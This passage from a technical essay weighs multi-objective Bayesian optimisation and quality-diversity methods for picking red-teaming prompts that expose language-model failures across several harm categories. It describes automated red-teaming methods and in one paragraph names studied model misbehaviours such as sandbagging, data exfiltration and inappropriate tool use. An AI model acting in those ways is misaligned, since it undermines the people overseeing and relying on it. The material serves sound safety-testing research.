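where $s(x)$ is the list of the prompt's scores. With only one category, this reduces to ordinary expected improvement over the highest score so far. Yang, Deutz and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement Using Box Decomposition Algorithms*, trace the criterion to a 2005 proposal by Emmerich and show how to calculate it exactly.

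Their method splits the undominated space, where a new result would add area, into boxes. For two categories and a front of $n$ prompts, it needs $n+1$ boxes, each open at the top. Box $i$ runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in category A and starts at height $b_i$ in category B. A response with scores $(a,b)$ fills a rectangle of width $\min(a,u_i)-l_i$ and height $b-b_i$ in the box. If either the width or the height is negative, it fills nothing.

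The average height is the expected improvement in B over $b_i$. The average width is the expected improvement in A over $l_i$ minus the expected improvement in A over $u_i$, because anything beyond $u_i$ belongs to the next box. If the two predictions are independent, the average area is the product of the average width and height. The formula in the paper is longer, but it simplifies to

$$\text{EHVI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\bigl[\text{EI}_A(l_i)-\text{EI}_A(u_i)\bigr]\,\text{EI}_B(b_i).$$

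Take a candidate W, with a predicted score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each category. The current front has three prompts, so there are four boxes:

| Box's range in A | Starts in B at | Average width | Average height | Average area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2000 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2917 | 0.1083 | 0.0316 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1075 | 0.5000 | 0.0537 |
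| 0.8 upwards | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.6000 | 0.0005 |

The areas add up to 0.0875, slightly more than the 0.08 gained from a response at exactly (0.6, 0.6), because lucky scores add more area than unlucky ones lose.

U and V, the two candidates from the single-category example, now need predictions in B as well. Suppose U is a near relative of P1 and V is still unlike anything the team has tried:

| Candidate | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | EI in A alone, over 0.8 | EI in B alone, over 0.7 | EHVI | Probability of any gain |
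|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.84 |
| V | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 0.47 |
| W | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.088 | 0.97 |

Separate searches for the worst case in A and in B would both send V, and both would rate W as close to worthless. EHVI puts W first because no tested prompt is that severe in both categories at once. (The normal distribution again flatters V by allowing scores above 1. Counting those as 1 lowers its EHVI to 0.060.)

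V's average gain also doesn't show that more than half the time V would add nothing. Wang, Yang and Affenzeller (2024), in *Probability Distribution of Hypervolume Improvement in Bi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, argue that the average is a poor guide when the gain is this spread out. They derive the full distribution of the gain for two objectives and rank candidates by the probability that the gain reaches a chosen minimum. On many of their 14 standard test problems, this method did significantly better than EHVI when the surrogate was very uncertain. A surrogate is usually that uncertain early in a small budget, so the result is relevant to red teaming, although the derivation covers only two categories.

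EHVI gives a value near zero to every candidate that the front almost certainly dominates, which makes these candidates hard to tell apart. Wang and colleagues instead give a dominated result a negative value, equal in size to the dominated area that lies above it in both categories. P4 would get −0.04, and a result closer to the front would get a value nearer zero.

### Choosing the reference point

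So far the reference point has been (0, 0). With this choice, a response that scores 1 in A and 0 in B adds nothing to the hypervolume because its rectangle has no height, even though 1 is the highest severity the judge can record in A.

If the user wants the extremes of the front, Yang and colleagues advise choosing a reference point that every member of the front dominates. Moving the reference point to (−0.1, −0.1) gives the response at (1, 0) a gain of 0.02. The gain from a response at (0.6, 0.6) stays at 0.08, because P1 and P3 enclose the area it adds. With the reference point at (−0.4, −0.4), the two gains are equal, and with a lower one the team would prefer the response at (1, 0). The choice of reference point therefore affects how much weight prompts that are severe in only one category receive, and a team can set this weight without noticing.

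The failure threshold would be a bad reference point here, although it worked well as the reference score for one category. With the reference point at (0.5, 0.5), the example's hypervolume is zero despite its three failures, because P1 and P3 each fall below the threshold in one category and P2 only just reaches it in both. The search would reward only responses that score above 0.5 in both categories, even though a response needs to reach the threshold in only one to count as a failure.

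### Random weights

A simpler approach combines the category scores into one score and applies ordinary expected improvement to it. The combining step is known as scalarisation. ParEGO, a method that Knowles published in 2006, draws new random weights for each choice. Adapted to severity scores between 0 and 1, its combined score is

$$g_w(x) = -\max_j w_j\bigl(1-s_j(x)\bigr) - \alpha\sum_j w_j\bigl(1-s_j(x)\bigr),$$

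where the weights $w_j$ sum to 1 and $\alpha$ is a small constant. The main term is the prompt's largest weighted shortfall from a score of 1. With weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, P1 has the best combined score. Equal weights put P2 first, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 put P3 first. Varying the weights therefore moves the search along the front.

A weighted average would be simpler still, but it can miss part of the front. If P2 had scored 0.42 in both categories, no tested prompt would dominate it, yet P1 or P3 would score higher under every weighted average. The shortfall formula with equal weights would rank P2 first.

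Golovin and Zhang found a way to choose random weights that pursues hypervolume directly. For two categories, the idea follows from calculating the area in polar coordinates. Draw a ray from the reference point at a random angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees, and let $\rho(\theta)$ be the distance at which it leaves the shaded region. Then

$$\text{HV} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^{\pi/2}\rho(\theta)^2\,d\theta = \frac{\pi}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\rho(\theta)^2\bigr].$$

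With the reference point at (0, 0), a prompt with scores $(a,b)$ covers the ray at angle $\theta$ up to a distance of $\min(a/\cos\theta,\ b/\sin\theta)$. Squaring this distance gives the prompt a single score for that angle. The hypervolume is $\pi/4$ times the highest score among the tested prompts, averaged over all angles. A team can therefore draw one direction at a time and try to raise the score in that direction, without calculating any boxes.

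Methods that use random weights need enough draws to capture a Pareto front with a complicated shape, as Steinberg, Wijesinghe and colleagues point out in *Amortized Active Generation of Pareto Sets* (2025). A few hundred draws cover the possible trade-offs between two categories thoroughly but leave large gaps when there are six.

### Noisy scores

EHVI treats recorded scores as exact, so random variation in responses can distort it, just as it can distort ordinary expected improvement. Suppose P1's true average in A is equally likely to be 0.8, as recorded, or 0.5. A candidate that scores exactly (0.7, 0.2) would gain 0.02 in the first case. In the second, P1 is at (0.5, 0.1), so P2 dominates it and the candidate would gain 0.04. The correct value is the average, 0.03, but plain EHVI would use 0.02.

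Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2021), in *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, build this averaging into the criterion:

$$\text{NEHVI}(x) = \int \text{EHVI}(x\mid\mathcal{P}_f)\,p(f\mid\mathcal{D})\,df.$$

In practice, the computer draws a plausible set of true scores $f$ for the tested prompts from the surrogate, given the data $\mathcal{D}$. It then calculates the front $\mathcal{P}_f$ and the candidate's gain for that draw, repeats this for many draws, and averages the gains.

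In a demonstration with noise at 5% of each objective's range, plain EHVI used its budget following up results that were good by chance, and the front it found was clustered. Replacing the recorded scores with the surrogate's predicted means also left clusters, while noisy EHVI found a well-spread front. Over 100 runs of each main benchmark, with noise from 1% to 10% of the range, noisy EHVI and a faster approximation to it beat all the other methods. When tests ran one at a time, however, the version with predicted means came close behind, as did plain EHVI on some problems, so the advantage of noisy EHVI in that setting was smaller than the demonstration suggests.

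In these experiments, Daulton and colleagues gave the surrogates the noise level on every problem except one about video streaming. A red team would have to estimate it, and Larsen's results suggest that it varies a lot from one kind of prompt to another. The criterion also concerns a prompt's average severity, so a team that cares about the worst of 20 responses would need a surrogate for that instead.

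### Choosing a batch

A batch's joint gain is usually less than the sum of its members' separate gains because their areas overlap. A response at (0.6, 0.6) gains 0.08 and one at (0.7, 0.2) gains 0.02, but together they gain only 0.09. Two responses at (0.6, 0.6) together gain 0.08, the same as one alone, so the criterion discourages near-copies without a separate penalty.

Daulton and colleagues' 2020 method calculates the joint gain by adding the individual areas, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, adding back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For a batch of $q$ prompts, it must evaluate $2^q-1$ combinations in every box, which is 255 for a batch of eight and more than four billion for a batch of 32.

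The 2021 method avoids this growth by choosing one prompt at a time. After each choice, it adds the prompt's simulated scores to the front in every random draw, recalculates the boxes and selects the next prompt. With exact calculations, this greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the joint expected gain of the best possible batch. In a two-objective test with 100 evaluations, simulating the possible results of pending tests and averaging over them worked better than filling in their predicted means.

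### Separate surrogates or a joint one

All the calculations above can use a separate Gaussian process for each category. A joint surrogate also models how severity in one category relates to severity in another. The simplest version sets the covariance between the score of prompt $x$ in category $j$ and the score of prompt $x'$ in category $l$ to

$$\text{Cov}\bigl[s_j(x),\,s_l(x')\bigr] = B_{jl}\,k(x,x').$$

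Here $k$ is the kernel, rescaled so that $k(x,x)=1$, and the matrix $B$ holds the variances and covariances of the categories. If the off-diagonal entries of $B$ are zero, the categories share only the kernel.

Sharing information between categories can help when some scores are missing. Suppose categories A and B each have a prior mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If a response scores 0.9 in A and hasn't been rated in B, the joint surrogate predicts a score of 0.78 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.18. This could be useful if an automatic judge scores A and scarce human raters score B.

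When the judge scores every response in every category, sharing does surprisingly little. Let $\mathbf{y}$ contain all the scores, category by category, measured from their prior means. Without noise, the predicted scores of a new prompt, also measured from those means, are

$$(B\otimes\mathbf{k}_x^{\top})(B\otimes K)^{-1}\mathbf{y} = (I\otimes\mathbf{k}_x^{\top}K^{-1})\,\mathbf{y}.$$

Here $\otimes$ means multiplying each entry of one matrix by a whole copy of the other. Without noise, $B$ cancels, so each category's predicted mean depends only on its own past scores, as it would with separate surrogates. Noise generally prevents this cancellation, because scores in one category can then help show whether a high score in another was a fluke.

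Even without noise, a joint surrogate can change which prompt has the highest EHVI, because its predictions for a prompt remain correlated across categories. The gain in each box is a width that grows with the A score times a height that grows with the B score. A positive correlation makes large widths and heights occur together more often, which raises the average gain. The product formula for independent predictions no longer applies, so the team has to average the gain over random draws.

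Sharing information across categories is misleading when the relationship between them changes from one topic to another, because the formula applies the same $B$ to every prompt. Two harms might rise together on prompts that invite insults but be unrelated on prompts about medicine. If the unrelated response above scores 0.1 in category B, the joint surrogate's prediction is almost four standard deviations too high. A separate surrogate with no nearby tests in category B would have predicted 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is imprecise but much less wrong.

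Sharing also adds parameters to estimate. $B$ has 21 separate entries for six categories and 78 for twelve, and a few hundred tests with few failures may not determine them well. Daulton and colleagues used a separate surrogate for each objective in their experiments, and the exact formulas of Yang and colleagues assume independence, so those results don't show whether sharing improves the choice of tests. Separate surrogates seem the safer default when every response gets a full set of scores.

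### What happens with many categories

Adding categories makes it harder for one prompt to dominate another, so the front grows. Suppose the scores are continuous and independent, and rank $n$ prompts from most to least severe in A. Only a prompt higher in the ranking can dominate a given prompt. With two categories, the $k$-th prompt is therefore undominated if it has the highest B score among the first $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. For 200 prompts, the expected size of the front is $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{200}$, or about 6. The same argument gives the expected number $M_d(n)$ for $d$ categories from the numbers for one category fewer:

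$$M_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{M_{d-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad M_1(k)=1.$$

Yang and colleagues give the number of boxes as $n+1$ for two categories and at most $2n+1$ for three, where $n$ is now the size of the front. For four or more, it grows in proportion to $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Combining these results gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Categories | Expected front among 200 prompts | Boxes |
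|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | about 7 |
| 3 | 18 | about 37 |
| 4 | 39 | on the order of 1,500 |
| 5 | 67 | on the order of 4,500 |
| 6 | 97 | on the order of 900,000 |
| 12 | 193 | on the order of 50 trillion |

For four or more categories, the figures show only how fast the number grows, because they leave out an unknown constant factor. The exact formula also has $2^{d-1}$ terms per box, or 32 for six categories, and the team has to evaluate it for every candidate in the pool. Yang and colleagues' algorithm was much faster than an older one, which couldn't finish a single five-objective calculation within 30 minutes once the front had more than 30 members. Part of the difference may be because theirs ran in compiled C++ and the older one in MATLAB.

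With twelve independent categories, the number in the AILuminate benchmark, about 193 of the 200 prompts would be undominated. Being on the front would then barely distinguish one prompt from another, which is a problem in addition to the computing power required. Real harm scores should produce smaller fronts, because many prompts score zero in every category and related harms tend to occur together. How much smaller has to be measured for the particular model and judge.

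To reduce computation, the approximation in the 2021 paper uses a single random draw instead of averaging over many. Daulton and colleagues report that it handled five-objective problems, and they believe it was the first method based on hypervolume improvement to do so. With more than five objectives, a team could use random weights, approximate the boxes or merge categories into a few groups. Merging is the easiest to explain to readers of the results, but if the team averages the scores within a group, one harm can again hide another. Taking the highest score in each group avoids this.

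### How the methods compare

The 2020 study by Daulton and colleagues compared EHVI with other methods on four problems, with 20 trials of each problem. Two were artificial functions. The third was to choose the thickness of five parts of a car's frame to reduce its mass and two measures of crash damage, using a formula in place of crash tests. The fourth was to tune four settings of a simulated video-streaming service for high picture quality and few interruptions. When tests ran one at a time, EHVI reached a higher hypervolume than every other method on all four problems. The other methods included an updated ParEGO and quasi-random sampling, which spreads tests evenly without using earlier results.

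EHVI took longer to choose its tests. These are the average times in seconds on a graphics card for the car problem, which has three objectives:

| Method | One test | Batch of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights with random draws from the surrogate | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Updated ParEGO | 3.4 | 39.7 |
| EHVI (2020 version) | 10.4 | 255.7 |

Taking four minutes to choose eight tests adds little time if each test is a 40-minute agent task. If the tests are for a chatbot that answers in a second or two, the team could have run over a hundred more of them in those four minutes. Much of the computation went into searching a continuous space of designs, so the times would be different for a team that ranks a fixed pool.

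With 224 evaluations in total, the noisy version also generally reached the highest hypervolume as the batches grew, ahead of the methods based on random weights.

These benchmarks have at most a dozen inputs, while a prompt embedding has hundreds. Steinberg's team developed A-GPS, a method for designing sequences such as proteins, which are closer to text. It learns to generate candidates for the Pareto front instead of ranking a pool. In each round, it trains a classifier to recognise undominated designs, then trains a generative model to produce designs that the classifier rates highly. The user can specify a preferred trade-off, and the model generates designs to match it without retraining.

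Steinberg and colleagues prove that the classifier estimates the probability that a new design will increase the hypervolume. This avoids the boxes but does not account for the size of the increase. Among the three candidates above, U (probability 0.84) would rank ahead of V (0.47), even though V's expected gain is three times as large. The generative model partly offsets this by producing varied designs.

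A-GPS was designed for sequences, but the team also ran a secondary test on artificial continuous problems, with mixed results. Each method began with 64 results and added ten batches of five, and the team repeated this ten times. The two hypervolume methods beat A-GPS on both problems with two objectives, but they couldn't scale to a problem with six objectives, where A-GPS beat a noisy version of ParEGO.

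One sequence task was to design short proteins that scored well on both an artificial fitness function and a measure of how natural they looked. Each run started with 128 sequences and added 40 batches of 32. A-GPS performed about as well as its predecessor, a method by the same group without the preference feature. Both tended to do better than LaMBO-2, which uses EHVI to guide a generative model. In a task on real fluorescent proteins, LaMBO-2 led early, but A-GPS overtook it as LaMBO-2's designs became less varied. The preference feature, which lets users specify a trade-off, seems to improve convenience more than hypervolume.

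A red team might want to use this method to request, for example, prompts likely to be severe in harm A and moderate in harm B. But even the smallest sequence experiment used more than 1,400 evaluations, and the method is reportedly sensitive to the generative model it starts from. It would also write new prompts, so a comparison with selection from a fixed pool would not separate the advantage of having new prompts from the advantage of choosing prompts better.

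### Use on language models

No published study appears to choose prompts by hypervolume, or by any other Pareto criterion, over several harm categories of a language model. *REPRO* (2026), which is among the closest work, treats red teaming as a problem with four objectives: an attack's success rate, how well it transfers between deployment settings, how easily filters detect it, and its length. These are all properties of the attack, so *REPRO* does not address trade-offs between kinds of harm.

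*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses categories of misbehaviour, including data exfiltration, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and inappropriate tool use. Its coverage requirement ensures that no category is left out, which hypervolume doesn't guarantee when the reference point is (0, 0). But the requirement applies to the finished set and doesn't estimate how much one more test is likely to add.

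A first trial could use Lee and colleagues' GPT-3 dataset, which already has recorded scores for both toxicity and profanity, so the trial would need no new scoring. A researcher could replay the search on this dataset with EHVI, with ParEGO and with a pair of single-category searches, giving each approach the same total number of queries. But the two harms overlap heavily, so a good result would be weak evidence of how the methods perform on harms that rarely occur together.

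## Does the Pareto front contain the failures a red team needs?

Suppose the team's next prompt, P5, scores 0.75 in category A and 0.05 in category B. It is a clear failure in A, more severe than P2. But P1 scored 0.8 and 0.1, so it dominates P5, and P5 adds nothing to the hypervolume. Moving the reference point doesn't change this, because P5's rectangle always lies inside P1's.

Whether this matters depends on how different the two prompts are. If P5 is a paraphrase of P1, the team has learned little from it and a gain of zero is about right. If P1 is a medical question and P5 is a request for a short story, the two failures probably have different causes, and a developer who fixes the first may not fix the second. Hypervolume is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores.

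The problem gets worse as the search finds higher-scoring prompts. Score combinations that count as failures, with at least 0.5 in A or B, cover an area of 0.75 in the unit square. The current front dominates only 0.07 of that 0.75. A single prompt that scored 0.9 in both categories would dominate 0.56, so about three quarters of all failing combinations would add nothing to the front.

The team would still record any dominated failure it found, but it would stop looking for them. Once the surrogate predicts with little uncertainty that a group of prompts will score near (0.75, 0.05), their EHVI is close to zero, so the team sends other prompts. Lowering the reference score fixes the same flaw in ordinary expected improvement, but hypervolume has no equally simple fix.

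A team could also collect prompts just behind the front, but closeness to the front is a poor guide to whether a prompt fails. Malkomes, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Pareto Efficient Frontier*, mention an earlier proposal to collect nearly optimal solutions in "Pareto shells". If the team sets aside P1, P2 and P3, the next layer consists of P5, which is a failure, and P4, which is harmless at (0.3, 0.3). If the target model is safe enough, even the front can consist entirely of harmless prompts.

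### What the front is good for

The Pareto front suits a team that wants to know how severe the harms can get, separately and together. Candidate W ranked first under EHVI because it is likely to be fairly severe in both categories. A response that combines two harms may well deserve attention before a slightly more severe example of only one.

The team also doesn't have to decide how to weigh severity in one category against severity in another. Whether P1 is worse than P3 depends on values, and whoever reads the results can make that judgment. The reference point still introduces some weighting during the search. A developer with time to read only a few responses would do well to start with those on the front.

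With many categories, fewer failures are dominated, but this is not much of a defence, because the front then includes nearly every prompt tested.

### Pareto search in a car park

The best evidence on the objection comes from software testing. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) present a theoretical argument and an experiment in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*

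The argument compares the dimensions of the Pareto front and the failure region. With two scores, the failures fill an area of the score plane, but the Pareto front is at most a curve, so it can't cover that area. With $m$ scores, the front has at most $m-1$ dimensions and the failure region has $m$. They also claim that, in the input space, the Pareto-optimal set has at least one dimension fewer than the failure region.

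That second claim is not true in general. If inputs lie in a plane and each of three objectives rewards closeness to a different corner of a triangle, every point in the triangle is Pareto-optimal, so the optimal set has as many dimensions as the plane. But red teaming usually involves only a few categories and hundreds of embedding dimensions, so the argument should hold there if severity varies smoothly. In a finite pool of 200 prompts with two independent categories, about 6 prompts are on the front, so if 20 are failures, the front misses most of them.

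But a search tests many prompts before it reaches the front, and some of those may also expose failures. Sorokin and colleagues therefore counted every failure found during a search, including those the front later dominated.

Their first system was an automated valet parking system from Bosch, running in a simulator. A pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and crosses the car's path. The search could vary the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and when the pedestrian starts walking. Its two objectives were to bring the car close to the pedestrian and to have it moving fast when it got there. A test failed if the car was both too close and too fast.

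They compared random sampling with three Pareto methods, giving each 2,000 simulations and repeating each search ten times. NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the least dominated tests and creates new ones by combining and altering them. A diversified version of NSGA-II adds a third objective, distance from earlier finds, and replaces the weakest tests in each generation with random ones. OMOPSO moves a swarm of tests through the input space towards the best results so far.

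To measure coverage, they first ran 15,625 simulations on an even grid, which took about 43 hours, and noted which ones failed. Coverage is the average distance from each of these known failures to the nearest failure that the search found, so lower is better:

| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random sampling | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
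| Loosest | 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Stricter | 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strictest | 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Random sampling had the best average in every row, despite finding far fewer failures. In one run under the loosest definition, its 89 failures were spread across the failure region while NSGA-II's 429 were bunched together, though a team that counted failures would have picked NSGA-II.

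The differences are less certain when failures are rare. Random sampling's lead over NSGA-II was not statistically significant under the strictest definition of failure, and its lead over the diversified version was not significant under either of the two stricter definitions.

The second system was a classifier of handwritten digits. The searches bent the strokes of 20 images of the number 5 to make the classifier misread them, with 1,000 tests per search. Random sampling covered the failures significantly better than all three Pareto methods under all three definitions of failure. This is a weaker test of the objection because only one of the two objectives, making the classifier confidently wrong, counted towards failure. The other was to make the digit dimmer, so part of the search effort went into something that was never a failure in itself. Failures were also very common, at 18–27%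 of the reference grid, which makes them easy to find by random sampling.

### How far this carries over to language models

The parking problem has three inputs, so 2,000 random tests cover its input space about as densely as a grid with 12 or 13 points per side. In ten dimensions, the same number of tests would match a grid with only about two points per side. Random prompts can't fill an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, and they can only be as varied as the pool they come from.

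Failure rates matter at least as much. As failures fell from 3.6% of the grid to 0.4%, NSGA-II's average distance fell from 3.2 times that of random sampling to 1.6 times. If only one prompt in 10,000 produced a failure, 2,000 random queries would find none about 82% of the time. For a well-defended model, a method that finds a tight cluster of failures may be much more useful than one that searches more widely but finds none.

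The methods also differed from those in the last section. NSGA-II and OMOPSO have no surrogate, so they give no extra weight to tests whose results are uncertain. EHVI does, and might explore more widely, at least early on. The definition of failure differed too, because the parking system failed only when two conditions held at once, while a red team counts a response as a failure if it reaches the threshold in any category.

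The difference between finding many failures and covering the range of them does carry over. A team that claims good coverage should compare its method with random sampling, and should measure how the failures are spread as well as how many there are. This doesn't mean that random sampling is the best way to test a language model.

### Spreading tests over the failure region

Malkomes and colleagues suggest no longer aiming for the Pareto front when acceptable thresholds are known. Their method, constraint active search, comes from engineering design. The user sets a minimum for each objective, and the search looks for varied designs that meet all the minimums. The method also needs a resolution $r$, the distance below which a second design is too similar to the first to be informative.

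On a pool of prompts, the method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate Gaussian process to each category's scores.
2. For every prompt in the pool, calculate the probability $p(x)$ that it belongs to the target set.
3. For each candidate, list the prompts within distance $r$ of it, including itself, and remove any that are already within $r$ of a tested prompt.
4. Add up the probabilities of the remaining prompts, and test the candidate with the highest total. If several tie, choose the one furthest from all earlier tests.

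The total is called expected coverage improvement:

$$\text{ECI}(x) = \sum_{x' \in N_r(x)\setminus N_r(X)} p(x'),$$

where $N_r(x)$ contains the prompts within $r$ of $x$, and $N_r(X)$ those within $r$ of any tested prompt.

Requiring every threshold would be wrong for red teaming, because of the three failures in the original table, only P2 reaches 0.5 in both categories. The change needed is small. If the predictions for A and B are independent, the team can replace the probability of reaching both thresholds, $p_A p_B$, with the probability of reaching at least one, $1-(1-p_A)(1-p_B)$. For the earlier candidates, the difference is large:

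| Candidate | Failure in A | Failure in B | Failure in both | Failure in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| V | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| W | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Suppose U has 12 pool prompts within $r$, counting itself, all as likely to fail as U, and the same holds for V. U is close to P1, which already covers 10 of U's 12 prompts, so U's total is about 2.0. None of V's 12 prompts are covered, so V's total is about 7.7 and the team sends V.

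This deals with the dominated failure. If P5 is more than $r$ from every earlier test, it counts in full, however severe P1 was. If P5 is a near-copy of P1, most of its neighbourhood is already covered, so it adds little value.

Malkomes and colleagues tested the method on eleven problems, with 20 trials each. One was to design the shape of tiny glass structures so that they reflect little light, both head-on and at an angle. It had two objectives and four inputs. These are some of the average results:

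| Method | Largest gap left in the target region | Acceptable designs found | Share of target region covered | Hypervolume (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 108 | 22 | 0.42 | 7.94 |
| Highest probability of success | 212 | 157 | 0.60 | 8.77 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 108 | 122 | 0.82 | 9.07 |
| Expected coverage improvement | 35 | 56 | 1.00 | 8.07 |

Always testing the design most likely to succeed found nearly three times as many acceptable designs as expected coverage improvement, but left much larger gaps. Bayesian optimisation had the highest hypervolume and still left 18% of the target region uncovered. (This version optimised one objective while constraining the other, so it was not EHVI.)

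The contrast was sharper on an artificial design problem with three objectives. Bayesian optimisation again had the best hypervolume but covered only 11% of the target region, compared with 14% for random sampling. Expected coverage improvement covered 73%, and it found about as many acceptable designs as the method that searched only for acceptable designs. High coverage and high hypervolume don't always conflict. In a problem about locating electrical activity in the brain, expected coverage improvement had both the best coverage (0.79) and the highest hypervolume.

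Expected coverage improvement is designed to increase the share covered, measured with the same $r$, so a good result on that measure is partly built in. The largest gap is a fairer measure, and there one of the entropy-based baselines narrowly beat expected coverage improvement on the artificial problem, at 0.24 against 0.27. In theory, with enough tests the largest gap is at most twice the smallest achievable, but the proof assumes that the target region is already known, and a red team runs tests because it doesn't know that region.

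For prompts, the hardest part would be choosing $r$. An engineer can take it from the precision of a machine tool, but embeddings have no comparable reference. If $r$ is too large, one harmless reply marks a whole topic as covered, including any prompts in it that would have caused failures. If it is too small, paraphrases count as new discoveries. When the resolution is unknown, Malkomes and colleagues suggest starting with a large value, such as 10% of the greatest distance between inputs, and shrinking it as the search goes on.

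They also give a reason for variety that seems to apply to red teaming. Some properties of a design, such as durability, can be measured only after manufacture, and a varied set is more likely to include a design that does well on them. In the same way, a varied set of failures gives human reviewers a better chance of noticing a harm the automatic judge had no category for.

### Less credit for each repeat

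Constraint active search spreads tests across the input space but gives no category priority over another. If 30 of the 32 failures found so far are in category A, another failure in A counts as much as one in B, provided their prompts are equally far from earlier tests.

Active search, the older method it builds on, searches for members of a rare class. *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-efficient Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) describes it as a special case of Bayesian optimisation in which each test gives a yes-or-no result and the rewards add up. With one class and an equal reward for each find, near-copies earn as much as any other find. Nguyen and Garnett developed a multiclass version in which each further find in the same class earns less.

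A logarithm is a natural choice for the reward. If the team has found $n_c$ failures in category $c$, the value of its collection is

$$V = \sum_c \log(1+n_c),$$

and one more failure in that category adds $\log\frac{n_c+2}{n_c+1}$. The first failure in a category is worth 0.69, the second 0.41 and the thirty-first 0.03. To rank a candidate, the team multiplies its probability of failure in each category by the value of one more failure there, and adds the results.

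After P5, the team has three failures in A and two in B, counting P2 in both. Another failure is worth 0.22 in A and 0.29 in B. U is almost certain to fail, but only in A, so its expected value is 0.218. V has a 40% chance of failing in each category, so its expected value is 0.205, slightly below U's. If the team already had 30 failures in A, U's value would drop to 0.031 and V's to 0.128, making V the better choice. In either case, W has a higher value than U or V because it is likely to fail in both categories.

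This rule counts P5 as one failure, so it gets no extra credit for severity beyond the threshold. The rule also doesn't use a distance between prompts, so the team doesn't have to choose $r$, but it could fill its quota in B with paraphrases of P3. The two ideas could be combined by giving diminishing credit for each category and ignoring candidates too close to earlier tests. How quickly credit should fall depends on the team's priorities, and a team that uses the logarithm by default sets that rate without considering them.

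### Archives with one place for each kind of attack

Red teams that generate prompts have mostly used a simpler method. Rainbow Teaming, published in 2024, keeps an archive of prompts in a grid, with harm categories along one side and attack styles along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. The search picks a prompt from the archive and a cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's category and style. The new prompt then goes to the target model, a judge compares the response with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the cell keeps the better prompt.

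This approach is called quality-diversity search because it looks for a good solution of every kind instead of the best overall. P1 and P5 both survive if P1 is written formally and P5 in slang, because they occupy different cells. If they share a style, P1 replaces P5, and the original objection still applies within that cell. RainbowPlus (2025) eases this problem by keeping several prompts in each cell. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (2025) trains several specialised attacking models to produce different kinds of attack.

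A grid is easy to explain, and its empty cells are easier to see than gaps in an embedding space. But an empty cell may mean either that the model is safe there or that the search ran too few tests there to find a failure. Twelve categories and ten styles make 120 cells, so a budget of 300 tests allows only two or three per cell. The grid also can't show variety that its designers didn't think to include.

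### Diversity as an objective in its own right

Another way to keep the dominated failure is to add variety as an objective and still use the Pareto front. Suppose the team scores each prompt on severity and on distance from earlier failures. If P5 is far from everything tested so far, P1 no longer dominates it, because P5 is less severe but more novel.

Trade-offs among success, diversity, coverage and realism differ from trade-offs between harm categories, although papers on both describe their results as Pareto fronts. A front over harm categories shows which combinations of harm the target model can produce. A front over the other objectives describes the tests, and may not show whether the model is more prone to one harm than another. A prompt can also become less novel as the search finds similar failures, while its severity stays the same.

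Most Pareto methods in testing and red teaming trade off qualities of the tests. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025, *The Pursuit of Diversity*) search for scenarios that are both likely to make a trained agent fail and different from one another, using a simulated walker, a self-driving car and a parking task. Jailbreak-Zero, a red-teaming method for language models, aims to balance coverage, diversity and realism.

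*TESTNAV* (2026) looks for combinations of image or input damage that hurt a system's performance while staying faithful to the original input. On a problem with a broad front, its Pareto search recovered the best trade-offs faster than the alternatives. Its area under the recall curve was 0.704, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search on a single combined score. This result is compatible with the parking study because *TESTNAV* measured how quickly each method found the front, while the parking study measured how well each method covered all the failures.

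STELLAR-D applies the idea to language models. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) describe each test as a list of features, such as its topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. A language model turns the list into a prompt, the target model responds and a judge scores the response. An evolutionary algorithm based on NSGA-II then combines and alters the most successful lists.

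The archive, which has no grid, admits a new failure only if the prompt's embedding is far enough from those of all stored failures. The search's objectives include the judge's score and distance from the archive, and it regularly replaces some of the weakest tests with new ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several replacements at a time and keeps the one furthest from the archive. The authors believe theirs is the first approach to make failure diversity an explicit objective in testing language-model applications. That is true only on a narrow reading, since Lee and colleagues were already penalising repetitive failures in 2023.

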